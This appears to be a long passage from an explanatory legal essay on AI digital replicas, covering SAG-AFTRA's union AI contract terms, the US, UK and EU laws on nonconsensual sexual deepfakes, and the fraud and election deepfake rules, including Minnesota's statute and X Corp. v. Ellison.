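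The actors filed a revised complaint on 31 July 2025, and Lovo again asked the court to dismiss the copyright claim, according to the litigation tracker ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Lovo later filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells a company's assets to pay its creditors, and the judge paused the case on 28 May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) puts the company's estimated assets at $245,224. No court has decided whether the allegations are true, and the actors might now collect very little even if they won on every claim.

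### The 2023 film and television contract

While Lehrman and Sage negotiated alone, by message, most actors in large American film and television productions work under a contract between SAG-AFTRA and the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which bargains for the studios. AI was one of the main issues in the actors' strike of 2023. SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* (2023) sets out the contract that followed, which has about seventeen pages on AI and separate rules for three kinds of replica.

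An employment-based replica is one a producer makes in connection with an actor's job on a particular film or programme. The 2023 text required the actor to take part physically, typically in a scan. The producer must give at least 48 hours' notice of the scan, or notice at the time of hiring if that is later. The producer also needs the actor's consent to make the replica and, in most cases, a further consent to use it, with a reasonably specific description of the use. Both consents can appear in the employment contract, but they must be clear and conspicuous, and the actor must sign or initial them separately. According to the union's FAQs, a paragraph in bold type is not enough without that signature.

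The producer needs no consent to use the replica or alter recorded footage if the performance remains "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". It may also adjust timing, pitch, costume and similar details without consent. These exceptions are sensible for ordinary editing, but the word "scripted" later caused trouble.

Consent is also tied to pay. If the replica performs scenes that the actor would otherwise have performed in person, the producer must estimate in good faith how many days she would have worked and pay her for them. If a studio hires an actor for one day and her replica then does three days' work, she would normally receive four days' pay. She also earns residuals, the payments performers receive when a production is shown again or in a new market. She gets nothing extra if her salary already covers those days, or if the replica only moves her from the front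 to the back seat of a car in a scene she has already filmed.

The studio still owns the replica. SAG-AFTRA describes the consent requirement as an exception, which the union won through bargaining, to the employer's ordinary rights in its own material. Under S. 4591, by contrast, the right initially belongs to the actor, and the studio needs a licence from her.

An independently created replica shows a recognisable actor playing a character in a film for which the producer has not employed that actor in the role. A studio might build the replica from old footage or license one the actor already has. The producer needs a signed consent that describes the use, and must bargain over the price, for which there was no minimum in 2023. Consent is unnecessary if the First Amendment would protect the use, for example as satire or in a biographical film. That exception does not apply to employment-based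 replicas, so a studio that has scanned an actor for a drama needs the actor's consent to use the scan in a parody.

The third category covers background actors, or extras. The producer must give them the same notice and get their consent. A producer may not use their replicas to avoid hiring them or to avoid hiring the minimum number of extras the contract requires for a scene. If a background actor's replica plays a principal role, the producer must pay the higher rate for principal performers. The rules do not cover "tiling", the old technique of copying filmed extras to fill out a crowd.

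All three kinds of consent remain valid after the performer's death unless she limited them. If she died without giving consent, the producer must ask whoever represents her rights, or the union if the producer cannot find that person. Disputes go to an arbitrator, who can award only money, so an actor who proves that a studio used her replica without permission cannot make the studio remove the scene.

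### What changed in 2026

SAG-AFTRA's members approved a new four-year contract in 2026 with 91.4% in favour, Screen Daily reports. It runs until 30 June 2030. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), which dates from before the vote, gives the most detailed account of the contract's AI terms.

A studio can now build a convincing replica of an actor from footage it has already shot, without scanning her. Under the 2023 definition of an employment-based replica, a producer could have argued that such a replica fell outside the rules because the actor had not physically taken part in making it. The union's bulletin *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) had already described participation as something an actor "might be asked" to do. The new contract closes the gap by giving "no scan" replicas the same protection as those made with the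 actor's participation.

The word "scripted" now has a narrower meaning too. It covers only a script the actor had received by the last day she performed the scene. Suppose an actor films a farewell scene in March, and in June the writers decide her character should confess to a murder. The producer changes her voice and lip movements to match. Under the old wording, the producer could say the scene was still "as scripted" because the June script contained a confession. Now the producer needs her consent, because she didn't have that script when she performed the scene.

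Producers must now pay at least the union's daily performer rate for an independently created replica, plus residuals where a human performance would earn them. The 2023 contract let producers use a replica to dub a performance into another language without the performer's consent, which the union defended at the time as standard industry practice. Producers will need consent for this only on productions that start principal photography on or after 1 July 2027.

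The new rule on strikes is the closest the contract comes to a right to withdraw consent. In 2023, SAG-AFTRA told members that if they had already consented to a use, a producer could go ahead with it during a strike, so a studio could have kept filming with replicas of striking actors. The 2026 contract forbids this wherever the use requires consent and the performer could have refused to work. The contract gives no similar right to an individual actor who regrets consenting.

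After the scan, producers must now also limit access to replicas to people with a legitimate business need and make commercially reasonable efforts to protect the replicas from copying. If a producer sells a replica, it remains responsible for the actor's contractual protections unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts those protections in writing. The union has 21 days to answer. Without such a rule, a failing company could sell its replicas to a buyer that had made no commitments to the actors.

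The contract bans producers from using a child's replica to show nudity or simulated sex. It also bans them from using fingerprints, palm prints or iris scans except for security or purposes related to the production.

Performers have much less control over training than over replicas. A producer that takes money from an outside company to let it train a publicly available generative model on union performances must notify SAG-AFTRA and, if asked, discuss the deal, including any payment. Individual actors can't veto the deal, so even if an actor refuses a replica of herself, her performances may still be used to train a model that generates other people.

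### Synthetic performers and "significant additional value"

A synthetic performer depicts no real person who could consent, so the 2023 contract involved the union instead. A producer who wanted to use one in a human role that a union member would otherwise have played had to notify SAG-AFTRA and bargain with it over compensation, "if any".

There was one exception, for characters with part of a real actor's face. If a producer typed an actor's name and a facial feature into a generator, and the resulting character had recognisably that actor's eyes or nose, the producer needed the actor's consent. Because the clause depends on the prompt, a producer who got the same nose by uploading an unnamed photograph could argue that it did not apply, even though the actor would be just as recognisable.

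Before the 2026 talks, many people expected the union to demand a payment for every synthetic performer, equal to what a human would have earned. The idea became known as the "Tilly Tax", after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. Two studio sources told TheWrap (*SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*) that the studios would not accept this because they did not want to set a price for something they had not yet done.

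The two sides agreed on a test instead. Producers declared that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production. They have to show this in comparison with both a human actor and a digital replica of one. If a studio wants a synthetic performer for a fall from a burning tower because the scene is too dangerous for a stunt performer, the union can reply that a replica of a real actor could take the same fall, and that the actor would get paid for it. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that synthetic performers and digital replicas differ very little in what they can do, so if he is right, few synthetic performers will pass the test.

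But the contract does not define the phrase, and "value" could mean many things. Crabtree-Ireland gave the example of a character who is itself synthetic. A studio might also claim that a famous virtual star sells tickets. If the union disagrees, it can go to arbitration and seek damages that may exceed a human actor's pay for the role. Crabtree-Ireland expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which is a long time for a production that has already booked its stages. The delay and the risk of a large award may deter studios more than the test itself, at least until arbitrators have decided a few cases.

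This rule is closer to a harm-based rule than a consent-based one, because it is meant to prevent a loss of work and it protects people who don't resemble the character on the screen.

### Commercials and video games

SAG-AFTRA's other contracts use the same basic categories with different terms. Its 2025 contracts for commercials also require 48 hours' notice before an actor works on a replica, according to DLA Piper (2025). When a replica appears in a commercial that the actor would otherwise have performed in person, she earns at least one and a half times the minimum session fee, plus the usual fees for running it and keeping it available. ILN IP Insider's *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (2025) explains that advertisers may generally use synthetic performers if saving money is not the main reason.

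That test depends on the advertiser's motive, while the film contract's test depends on what the synthetic performer adds. Motive is probably harder to police, because an advertiser can nearly always find a creative reason for a decision that also saves money, and the union would need internal emails to prove otherwise. An arbitrator can judge added value by looking at the production.

A video game can generate new lines in an actor's voice long after the actor has left the studio. The Interactive Media Agreement, which union members ratified in July 2025, requires the employer to report how it used a replica within 90 days of the game's release, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*. Without a report, an actor would have to play the whole game to find out which lines it had generated in her voice. The agreement also lets performers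 suspend their consent to new material during a strike.

### One scan, three uses

Suppose an actor on ordinary union rates signs up for a thriller in January 2027. She agrees to a scan, and filming begins in March. The studio later wants to use her replica in a sequel, a Spanish-language version of the first film and a car advertisement.

The studio normally has to ask for the actor's consent again before using her replica in the sequel. The 2023 rules, which the later contract builds on, do not let a producer obtain consent for a different film at the time of hiring, except for projects that the studio has already identified as a set, such as a trilogy. Even then, the studio must describe the replica's role in each film, and the early consent counts only if the studio also employs the actor in the sequel or she has died before production starts. If the thriller was a standalone film when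 she signed, she can refuse the sequel or ask for any fee at or above the daily rate.

The Spanish version needs no new consent because filming began before July 2027. If filming had been delayed until August, the studio would have had to ask for consent.

The advertisement needs a new signature and a separate negotiation. The film contract also applies the minimum from the union's commercials contract. If the session fee were $800, she would get at least $1,200 for each commercial, plus the other fees. She could also turn the advertisement down because she dislikes the car.

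A non-union actor could have given all three permissions on her first day. If her contract had described the sequel, the dubbing and the car advertisement in reasonable detail, neither AB 2602 nor the New York rule would have cancelled the clause, and under S. 4591 it could have lasted up to ten years. The union actor is better off mainly because the studio has to ask her later. By the time it wants the sequel, it has already hired her for the first film and may need her more than she needs the work.

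### When refusing costs the job

The same actor could have lost the job by refusing the original scan. When asked whether a producer can refuse to hire someone who will not agree to a replica, SAG-AFTRA answers, "The short answer is yes." The union repeated this in a bulletin to members, *A.I. Consent* (2024), explaining that producers could already insist on a scan and that the contract makes them say so in advance. Under the 2026 terms, a producer must also have a business reason for the scan that it can state, but it does not automatically have to tell the actor the reason.

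An actor who needs the money has little choice, even with 48 hours' notice. Critics of consent-based rules can fairly say that her signature shows only that she wanted the job. A star can strike out the clause, but a day player who tries will probably lose the part to someone who signs.

The union's best reply is that its contract requires more than a performer's signature. Even if she agrees reluctantly, the producer has to describe the use, pay for the days of work the replica replaces and ask again before putting it in an unrelated film. Neither she nor a rival can bargain these terms away to win the part. The terms limit what a producer can get from her consent, though they don't make it freely given. They work least well for uses within the original production, where the studio can ask for everything when it hires her.

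Actors can also refuse together. In December 2025, members of Equity, the British performers' union, backed refusing digital scans in an indicative ballot, according to Sky News' *SAG-AFTRA reaches tentative deal with studios in bid to avoid strikes*. A producer can replace one actor who refuses more easily than a whole cast. But an indicative ballot only tests opinion, and under British law Equity would need a formal ballot before it could call industrial action with legal protection.

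Union contracts don't protect performers who work outside them. Lehrman and Sage found their work on a freelance website, where no union had set a minimum price for a cloned voice or required the buyer to give a real name. They asked what the recordings were for and got clear written answers. A rule against vague clauses would not have helped them, because the terms they agreed to were specific and, if their allegations are true, Lovo broke those terms.

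## Sexual images: harm defined by the absence of consent

Consent matters under harm-based laws too, especially for sexual images. Two adults who generate nude pictures of themselves for their own amusement hurt nobody. If an acquaintance makes the same pictures and posts them, one of the couple could lose a job. Because the files may be identical, lawmakers who want to forbid only harmful uses have to make consent part of the offence.

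Rules against nonconsensual sexual images have far broader political support than the NO FAKES Act. The U.S. House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act by 409 votes to 2 and the Senate passed it by unanimous consent, according to *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, from the National Association of Attorneys General. Every state already had some protection against sharing intimate images without consent, but many of those laws did not cover AI-generated images.

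### The adult offence in the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* became law on 19 May 2025. It requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. It also makes it a crime for a person to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of an adult through an online service, if several other conditions are met.

A digital forgery is an intimate image that someone has created or altered with software and that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. The person in it must be identifiable by face, likeness or another distinguishing feature, such as a birthmark. This requirement establishes that there is a real person who could have agreed or refused, so a nude picture of an invented woman falls outside the offence. It does not itself test for consent or harm.

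The prosecutor must then prove that she did not consent to publication. Consent must be affirmative, conscious and voluntary, and it does not count if the publisher obtained it by force, fraud, misrepresentation or coercion. Consent to sexual images would therefore be invalid if the publisher obtained it by misleading her, as buyers allegedly misled Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage about their voice recordings. Consent to the creation of an image is not consent to its publication. If a woman lets her boyfriend generate a nude picture of her and he posts it after they separate without asking her, he has published it without consent.

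The prosecutor must also show that she did not voluntarily expose "what is depicted" in a public or commercial setting. This is also a consent test, but it concerns her past conduct. The same condition appears in the act's parallel offence for real images, where it makes sense, because someone who reposts a still from an actress's nude scene is showing what she chose to show. It fits forgeries badly, because a defendant could argue that an actress who once appeared nude on film had already exposed the body in the forgery. The better view is that she agreed to that film and not to an invented scene, but the text does not rule out the defendant's argument.

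The image also must not depict a matter of public concern. This condition protects free speech and has little to do with consent or harm. A forged nude of a senator could humiliate her even if a court found it contributed to political debate.

Only the last condition concerns harm. It requires that the publisher intended to cause psychological, financial or reputational harm, or that the publication did cause it. Most cases will meet this condition easily, because a woman who finds a forged nude of herself online can usually testify to her distress. A case could fail if a man posts the image on an anonymous forum for other users' gratification, hoping that she will never see it, and she never does. If the police find the post and tell her, her distress might supply the missing element and make the post a crime.

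For real images, the prosecutor must show that the publisher knew, or should have known, that the person reasonably expected privacy when someone took or obtained the picture. The act has no express consent condition for these images. The person in a forgery was never in front of the camera, so the act uses a consent condition instead. On this point, the rule for forgeries is more consent-based than the rule for real images.

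The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Threatening to publish a forgery in order to intimidate, extort or distress an adult carries up to 18 months. The act does not punish making a forgery.

### When the depicted person is a child

The offence for people under 18 has no consent condition, so a 17-year-old's agreement is no defence. It also drops the conditions on public concern and actual harm. Instead, the prosecutor must prove that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire. The maximum sentence rises to three years. Older federal statutes already cover images that qualify as child pornography, so this offence mainly applies to nude images that those statutes do not reach.

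The man on the anonymous forum would be guilty if the woman in his forgery were 16, because he posted it for sexual gratification. But the rule for minors is narrower in one respect, because it requires one of the listed intentions even when the forgery distresses the child. Someone who posts a forged nude of an adult is liable if it distresses her, even if he meant no harm.

### Creation without consent in England and Wales

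In England and Wales, harm can make the crime more serious but is not required for there to be one. PHB's *UK Online Safety Rules and Age Checks* (2026) explains that the basic offence of sharing an intimate image, real or fake, requires only that the person shown did not consent and that the sharer had no reasonable belief that they did. Intending to humiliate or distress the person, or to obtain sexual gratification, raises the maximum sentence. The man on the anonymous forum would be guilty there even if the woman never found out.

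Since 6 February 2026 the law has also covered making the image. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* made it an offence to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of an adult who does not consent, unless the maker reasonably believes that they do. The image has to look like a photograph or film, which excludes paintings and cartoons. The offence does not require anyone to see the image, and the prosecutor does not have to prove harm or a bad motive. The accused has a defence if they prove a reasonable excuse, a term the act does not define. The government must review that defence within two years.

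The act also makes it an offence to ask for such an image, even if nobody produces it and wherever in the world the person asked is. Without this second offence, someone could avoid liability by paying a stranger on a foreign website to make the image. Both offences currently carry a fine, up to six months in prison, or both.

The creation offence is both consent-based and harm-based, because Parliament singled out one class of image and presumed that making it without consent is harmful. The offence would not cover a holiday snapshot generated without consent. Parliament applied the harm test when it chose which images to include, before any case reached court.

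### Bans on nudification tools

A "nudification" tool turns an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* made it an offence in England and Wales, from 29 June 2026, to make, adapt, supply or offer anything for use as a generator of purported intimate images. "Anything" includes programs, electronic files and online services. The test is whether a reasonable person, looking at all the circumstances, would think the supplier was providing it for that use. An advertisement promising to undress classmates would be strong evidence of that purpose, but a general image generator that a few users misuse is a harder case.

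The definition of this offence does not mention consent, so a company that sells software for adults to make nude images of themselves could fall within it. To defend itself, the company must prove that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool without the depicted person's consent. In practice, this means it has to be able to check consent. A supplier faces up to three years in prison, six times the current maximum for a customer who makes an image. The higher maximum is defensible because one tool can produce images of thousands of people.

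The European Union has taken a similar position. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added to the AI Act a ban on AI systems that generate realistic intimate material of an identifiable person without "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The regulation's preamble explicitly links the absence of consent to harm, stating that non-consensual intimate material "constitutes sexual violence and abuse against individuals, in particular women".

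Under the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a company may not put a system on the market if the system is intended to produce such material, or if it lacks adequate safeguards and such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result. A user breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of producing such material, so generating a nude image by accident does not break it.

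The European ban is broader than the American and English offences in that it also covers sound. A sexual recording that uses a clone of a woman's voice but has no picture is neither a digital forgery under US law nor a purported intimate image under English law.

The standards of consent differ as well. English law accepts general consent that covers a particular act. If an adult performer told her subscribers they could generate any picture of her they liked, they could probably rely on that consent. A company selling the image generator in the EU would struggle to call it "specific".

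### The DEFIANCE Act

American victims still have no federal right to sue specifically over sexual replicas. The DEFIANCE Act would create one. The Senate passed it unanimously on 13 January 2026, during an uproar over sexual images on the platform X, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026). The bill was stalled in the House on 17 November, when Paris Hilton went to the Capitol to ask for a vote. She has said that more than 100,000 sexually explicit deepfakes of her exist online, CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on* (2026) reports. The bill faces the same January deadline as the NO FAKES Act.

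The U.S. Congress' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* (2025), in the version the Senate passed, would let a victim sue anyone who knowingly discloses a forgery, makes or keeps one intending to disclose it, or solicits and receives one. She would have to show that she did not consent and that the defendant knew this or recklessly ignored it, but not that she was harmed. She could claim a fixed $150,000, or $250,000 if the conduct was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment, and ask the court to let her use a pseudonym.

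If the defendant made the image with no plan to share it, the DEFIANCE Act would also require that he knew, or recklessly ignored, that making it had harmed the person depicted or was reasonably likely to. The bill would not require harm for publication, whereas the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires harm or an intention to harm. Congress was probably stricter about publication in the DEFIANCE Act partly because that bill would make people pay damages, while the TAKE IT DOWN Act can send them to prison.

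Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a defendant might argue that a large "AI-generated" stamp makes a forgery, viewed as a whole, distinguishable from a real picture. The DEFIANCE Act would rule out that argument because its definition applies regardless of what a label or the context implies. This is sensible, since a woman whose colleagues pass around a forged nude of her suffers even if they all know it is fake.

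A right to sue is of little use to a victim who cannot find the person she would sue. According to the bill's findings, victims may be unable to discover who made an image. The bill gives them ten years from discovering the violation to bring a claim.

### How common the abuse is, and whom it injures

*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) provides the broadest evidence. For this study, the polling company YouGov surveyed 16,693 adults in mid-2023 across ten countries, including the United States, Mexico, Poland and South Korea, with at least 1,600 in each. YouGov selected people from its panels to match each country's population by age, gender and region, and the researchers weighted the responses to correct the remaining imbalances.

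About 8.0% of respondents said that, since they turned 18, someone had digitally altered an image to show them nude or in a sexual way without their permission. The figure was 9.4% for men and 6.6% for women. In total, 22.6% had been victims of this or at least one of four other kinds of abuse, such as secret filming and threats to share an image.

Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024) reported much lower numbers in an earlier paper, *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*. They also surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries but asked about "deepfake pornography". Only 1.2% said that someone had created such images of them, and 2.2% reported being a victim in some form. The difference in wording probably explains most of the gap, because a crude cut-and-paste job is a digitally altered image but few people would call it a deepfake. The 8% figure therefore can't be taken as the share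 of adults depicted in AI-generated nudes.

Both figures are also old, given how quickly the technology has changed. *Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery (NCII) Abuse* (Matlach, Oehmig and von Bredow, 2026) describes a steep rise in such abuse as generative AI has let people with little technical skill produce realistic images.

The evidence on injury is less specific to replicas, because each victim in the 2025 paper answered about their most significant experience, which for many was a real photograph or a threat. Of these victims, 61.4% reported at least one harm, most often to their mental health (33.4%). Women were 1.69 times as likely as men to report damage to their mental health, while men were more likely to say they found the experience funny or flattering or were fine with it. An earlier survey of 957 victims, which Umbach and colleagues cite, found a similar split, with 61.1% reporting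 negative feelings and 38.9% reporting neutral or positive ones.

These answers support a legal presumption of harm, though not an assumption that every victim suffers. A law that requires proof of injury would treat the man who laughed differently from the woman who became depressed, but it would also make her describe her depression in court. A consent rule spares her that, but it also gives the man a claim he may not want. This matters little for a civil right, because he can decline to sue, but a criminal prosecution does not depend on his wishes in the same way.

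Self-reports can show how many people believe this has happened to them and how they say it affected them, but they cannot confirm that an image existed. They also cannot separate the effect of a forgery from that of the relationship in which it appeared, a serious problem because almost half of the perpetrators in the survey were current or former partners. The questionnaire did not include "no impact" as an option, and of 274 people who chose "other" and explained their answer, 74% wrote that they had suffered no impact. Most importantly, surveys cannot count victims who have never found out.

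### The image its maker never shares

The man in the second test case keeps his sexual image of a woman to himself. As long as she does not learn of it, he has caused none of the harms listed in the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Whether he has wronged her anyway is a separate moral question.

He has, however, created a risk that someone will steal and leak the file, or that he will use it against her after a quarrel. In the ten-country survey, 14.5% of respondents said that someone had threatened to share a nude or sexual image of them, and 9.7% that someone had stolen one from their device or account. A legislature can forbid the act because of that risk, just as it forbids drunk driving even when no one is hurt.

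If she finds the image on his laptop, she may well suffer even though nobody else has seen it. In *Violation of my body*, Brigham, Wei and colleagues asked 315 people in the United States what they would think of deepfakes of themselves made without their consent. Respondents strongly opposed creating them and opposed sharing them even more. Because the case was imagined, the answers measure attitudes, not injury. Some actual victims in the ten-country survey were less troubled. A Dutch woman wrote that a man had kept all his footage of her to himself and that she did not see a problem. But unlike the woman in the test case, she knew about the footage and could judge the risk.

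The table shows how far each measure reaches if the image depicts an adult.

| Measure | He keeps the image | He sends it to one friend | He posts it publicly | A company supplies the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | No | Unclear, because the act does not define "publish" | Yes, if he intends or causes harm | No |
| DEFIANCE Act (bill) | Only if he knew of, or recklessly ignored, actual or likely harm to her | Yes | Yes | No |
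| England and Wales | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it took all reasonable steps to prevent misuse |
| EU AI Act | Probably not | Left to national law | Left to national law | Yes, if the tool is meant for this or lacks adequate safeguards |

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended EU act, shows that users' duties still do not apply to individuals engaged in "purely personal non-professional activity". This general exemption seems to cover the man who makes a picture for himself, but the company that sold him the tool has no such exemption.

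Under the DEFIANCE Act, the woman depicted would have to learn of the image before she could sue, and by then she would probably be distressed. But she would have difficulty proving what the man who made it knew at the time. If he had hidden the file well, he could argue that he therefore had no reason to expect that making it would harm her.

English prosecutors do not face that argument, but the police still have to find the file. They might come across it while searching his devices for another reason, or trace him through a request on a forum or a tool company's payment records. If he ran a downloaded model on his own computer and told nobody, they will probably never discover the offence.

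## Deception: fraud, impersonation and elections

Deceptive replicas do harm when viewers take them for real recordings and act on that belief by sending money, buying a product or changing a vote. The victim is therefore often the viewer rather than the depicted person, whereas a forged nude can harm the person it depicts without fooling anyone. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. They were all replicas, and the employee transferred about HK$200 million (roughly US$25 million) to the fraudsters. The loss fell mainly on Arup, not on the officer whose face the fraudsters had copied.

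A clear label would have prevented that loss, because an employee who knew that a computer had generated the faces would hardly have sent the money. But a label would not have shown that the officer had agreed to the use of his or her face, which is why S. 4591 does not let publishers use a disclaimer as a defence. Consent does not prevent deception, since Arup would have been just as badly misled if the officer had sold the fraudsters a licence.

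### Fraud law and the FTC's impersonation rule

Fraud law already applies to replicas because it applies however someone tells the lie. To convict someone of wire fraud, a US federal crime, prosecutors must prove that the accused intended to defraud and used interstate electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property through a material falsehood. They do not have to prove that the scheme succeeded, whereas a victim who sues for fraud generally has to show that they relied on the lie and suffered a loss as a result. The maximum sentence for wire fraud is normally 20 years.

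The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can also sue over deceptive practices in commerce. This is easier under a specific rule, which lets the agency seek refunds and civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. Since 1 April 2024, the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024) has prohibited impersonating governments, businesses, and their officials or agents. The deception must be material and affect commerce. WilmerHale's *FTC Proposes Rule to Make Impersonating Government Entities and Businesses Unlawful* (2024) notes that the rule therefore leaves out purely artistic or recreational impersonation.

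If a scammer clones a bank manager's voice and asks a customer for her password, the FTC's rule applies because he is posing as an agent of the bank. The rule does not apply if he clones her grandson's voice and asks for bail money, although he has still committed fraud.

The FTC proposed to close this gap on the day it finalised the rule. In its press release, it cited surging complaints about impersonation and warned that AI-generated deepfakes could make the problem much worse. The ban would apply to anyone who "materially and falsely" poses as an individual in commerce or misrepresents an individual's endorsement, according to Mintz's *Proposed FTC Rule Would Hold AI Companies Liable for “Deepfake” Impersonation Scams* (2024). It would cover both a fake celebrity testimonial and the call from the grandson. A labelled parody would normally fall outside it, even without the celebrity's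 consent.

Under the proposal, companies would also be liable for supplying goods or services if they knew, or had reason to know, that someone would use them for unlawful impersonation. The FTC set that part aside in December 2024 and limited a hearing on 17 January 2025 to the proposed ban on impersonating individuals. It has not adopted that ban. The FTC's *Regulatory Agenda* (2026), published in August, lists the impersonation rule among current rulemakings but gives no details.

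On 24 September 2026 the FTC (2026) announced that it was considering a rule update to address platforms' role in promoting scams. In its notice, the agency argues that search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces have amplified impersonation by optimising advertisements whether or not the advertiser is legitimate, as MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026) reports. But the notice concerns government and business impersonation, according to Truth in Advertising's *Platforms That Profit from Imposter Scams Should Answer for Them* (2026), a post by a consumer group that supports new duties for platforms. Such an update might require a search engine to check who is behind an advertisement for passport services, but it would not extend the existing rule to the impersonation of individuals, such as the cloned grandson.

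### What state election laws require

Voters who believe a fake recording usually lose no money, so fraud law seldom helps them. In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received calls in a clone of President Biden's voice, urging them to save their votes for November instead of voting in the state's primary. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted arranging the calls. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million for falsifying the caller's number, which would have been the same violation if a human had read the script. In June 2025, a state jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate.

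More than half of US states now have laws specifically about election deepfakes. These laws differ in how close to an election they apply, what the publisher must intend, what must be false, and whether a label makes the material lawful.

| State | When it applies | Intent | What must be false | Effect of a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 30 days before an election | To injure a candidate or influence the result | A video, made to deceive, appears to show a real person doing something that never happened | No express exception |
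| Minnesota | 90 days before a nominating convention, or once absentee voting starts for a primary or general election | To injure a candidate or influence the result | A reasonable person would believe that the depicted person said or did something they did not | No express exception |
| Michigan | 90 days before an election | To harm a candidate and to change votes by deceiving voters | The material falsely represents what a person said or did | Makes distribution lawful |
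| Florida | No general time limit for political advertisements | To injure a candidate or deceive voters about a ballot issue | AI-generated content appears to show a real person doing something that did not happen | Required |

Time windows limit these laws to the period when a candidate has least time to correct a fake. They also restrict less political speech, which helps a state defend its law under the First Amendment. But a replica posted a week before the window opens can still be circulating on election day. In Minnesota, absentee voting for the general election of 3 November 2026 began on 18 September, so a fake speech posted on 10 September, with no convention approaching, would have been outside the window.

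The intent requirements protect someone who forwards a recording out of curiosity, but in Texas and Minnesota an intent to influence an election is enough, and almost everyone who makes a political video hopes to do that. Michigan's test is better aimed at deception because the distributor must also intend to change votes by making people believe the depicted person really said or did what the recording shows.

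Under these laws, falsity usually depends on whether the depicted event happened, not on whether the message is accurate. Suppose a campaign generates a video of its opponent reading aloud a tax plan she published last year. The video could meet the falsity test because she never gave the speech, even though a voter would learn something true about her policies. These laws would not cover a rival who misdescribed the same plan in a written leaflet.

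Requiring a label is less restrictive than banning the material. Under the Michigan law, the campaign could publish its video with the required disclaimer. A label suits a rule against deception, as long as voters notice it and nobody crops it out before sharing the clip.

### Minnesota's law and X Corp. v. Ellison

Minnesota's statute makes it a crime to disseminate a deepfake within the time window with intent to injure a candidate or influence the election result, if the person knows it is a deepfake or recklessly disregards whether it is. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* gives the window as 90 days before an election or convention, but FindLaw describes the narrower version in the table, which follows from a 2024 amendment. A candidate convicted of the offence can forfeit the nomination or the office.

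The Minnesota offence also requires that the depicted person did not consent to the material. If a candidate authorised a replica showing himself pulling a child from a flood, voters might choose him because of a rescue that never happened, and the offence would not apply. The consent condition makes sense if the aim is to protect candidates from forged words, but it does not address all of the harm to voters.

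The social media company X sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, in April 2025. According to Fortune, X argued that the law would criminalise "innocuous, election-related speech, including humor" and push platforms into censoring it. X also relied on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the federal law that protects online services from many claims over what their users post. In July the court let the section 230 claim continue but put X's constitutional claims on hold because an appeal in a related case, *Kohls v. Ellison*, concerned the same statute, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025).

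Judge Laura Provinzino rejected that claim on 2 December 2025 without deciding whether section 230 overrides the Minnesota law. She held that X lacked standing to sue because it had not shown that the law could harm it (Weld, 2025, *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*). Goldman, in *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet*, quotes the attorney general's argument that X's pleadings did not show that the company itself acts with the required state of mind when users post deepfakes.

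The ruling follows from how the offence is written. A user who fabricates a candidate's confession two weeks before polling day probably intends to influence the result, while a company that automatically hosts millions of posts usually has no such purpose. X's position would be weaker if its staff knew a particular video was fake and promoted it to help a candidate. California had instead required platforms to remove certain deepfakes, but Judge Mendez's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2025) barred the state from enforcing that requirement against X and the video site Rumble because the law conflicted with section 230.

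*Kohls v. Ellison* has not settled the free speech question either. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, are challenging Minnesota's political deepfake ban. MLex's *Minn. legislator, content creator fail to win deepfake law injunction appeal* (2026) reports that on 9 February 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal to suspend the law while their case continues. Franson had waited 16 months before asking for an injunction, which undercut her claim of urgency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The trial court had found that Kohls lacked standing because he labelled his videos as parody, so a reasonable person would not take them for real speech. A label can therefore matter in Minnesota even though the statute has no labelling exception.

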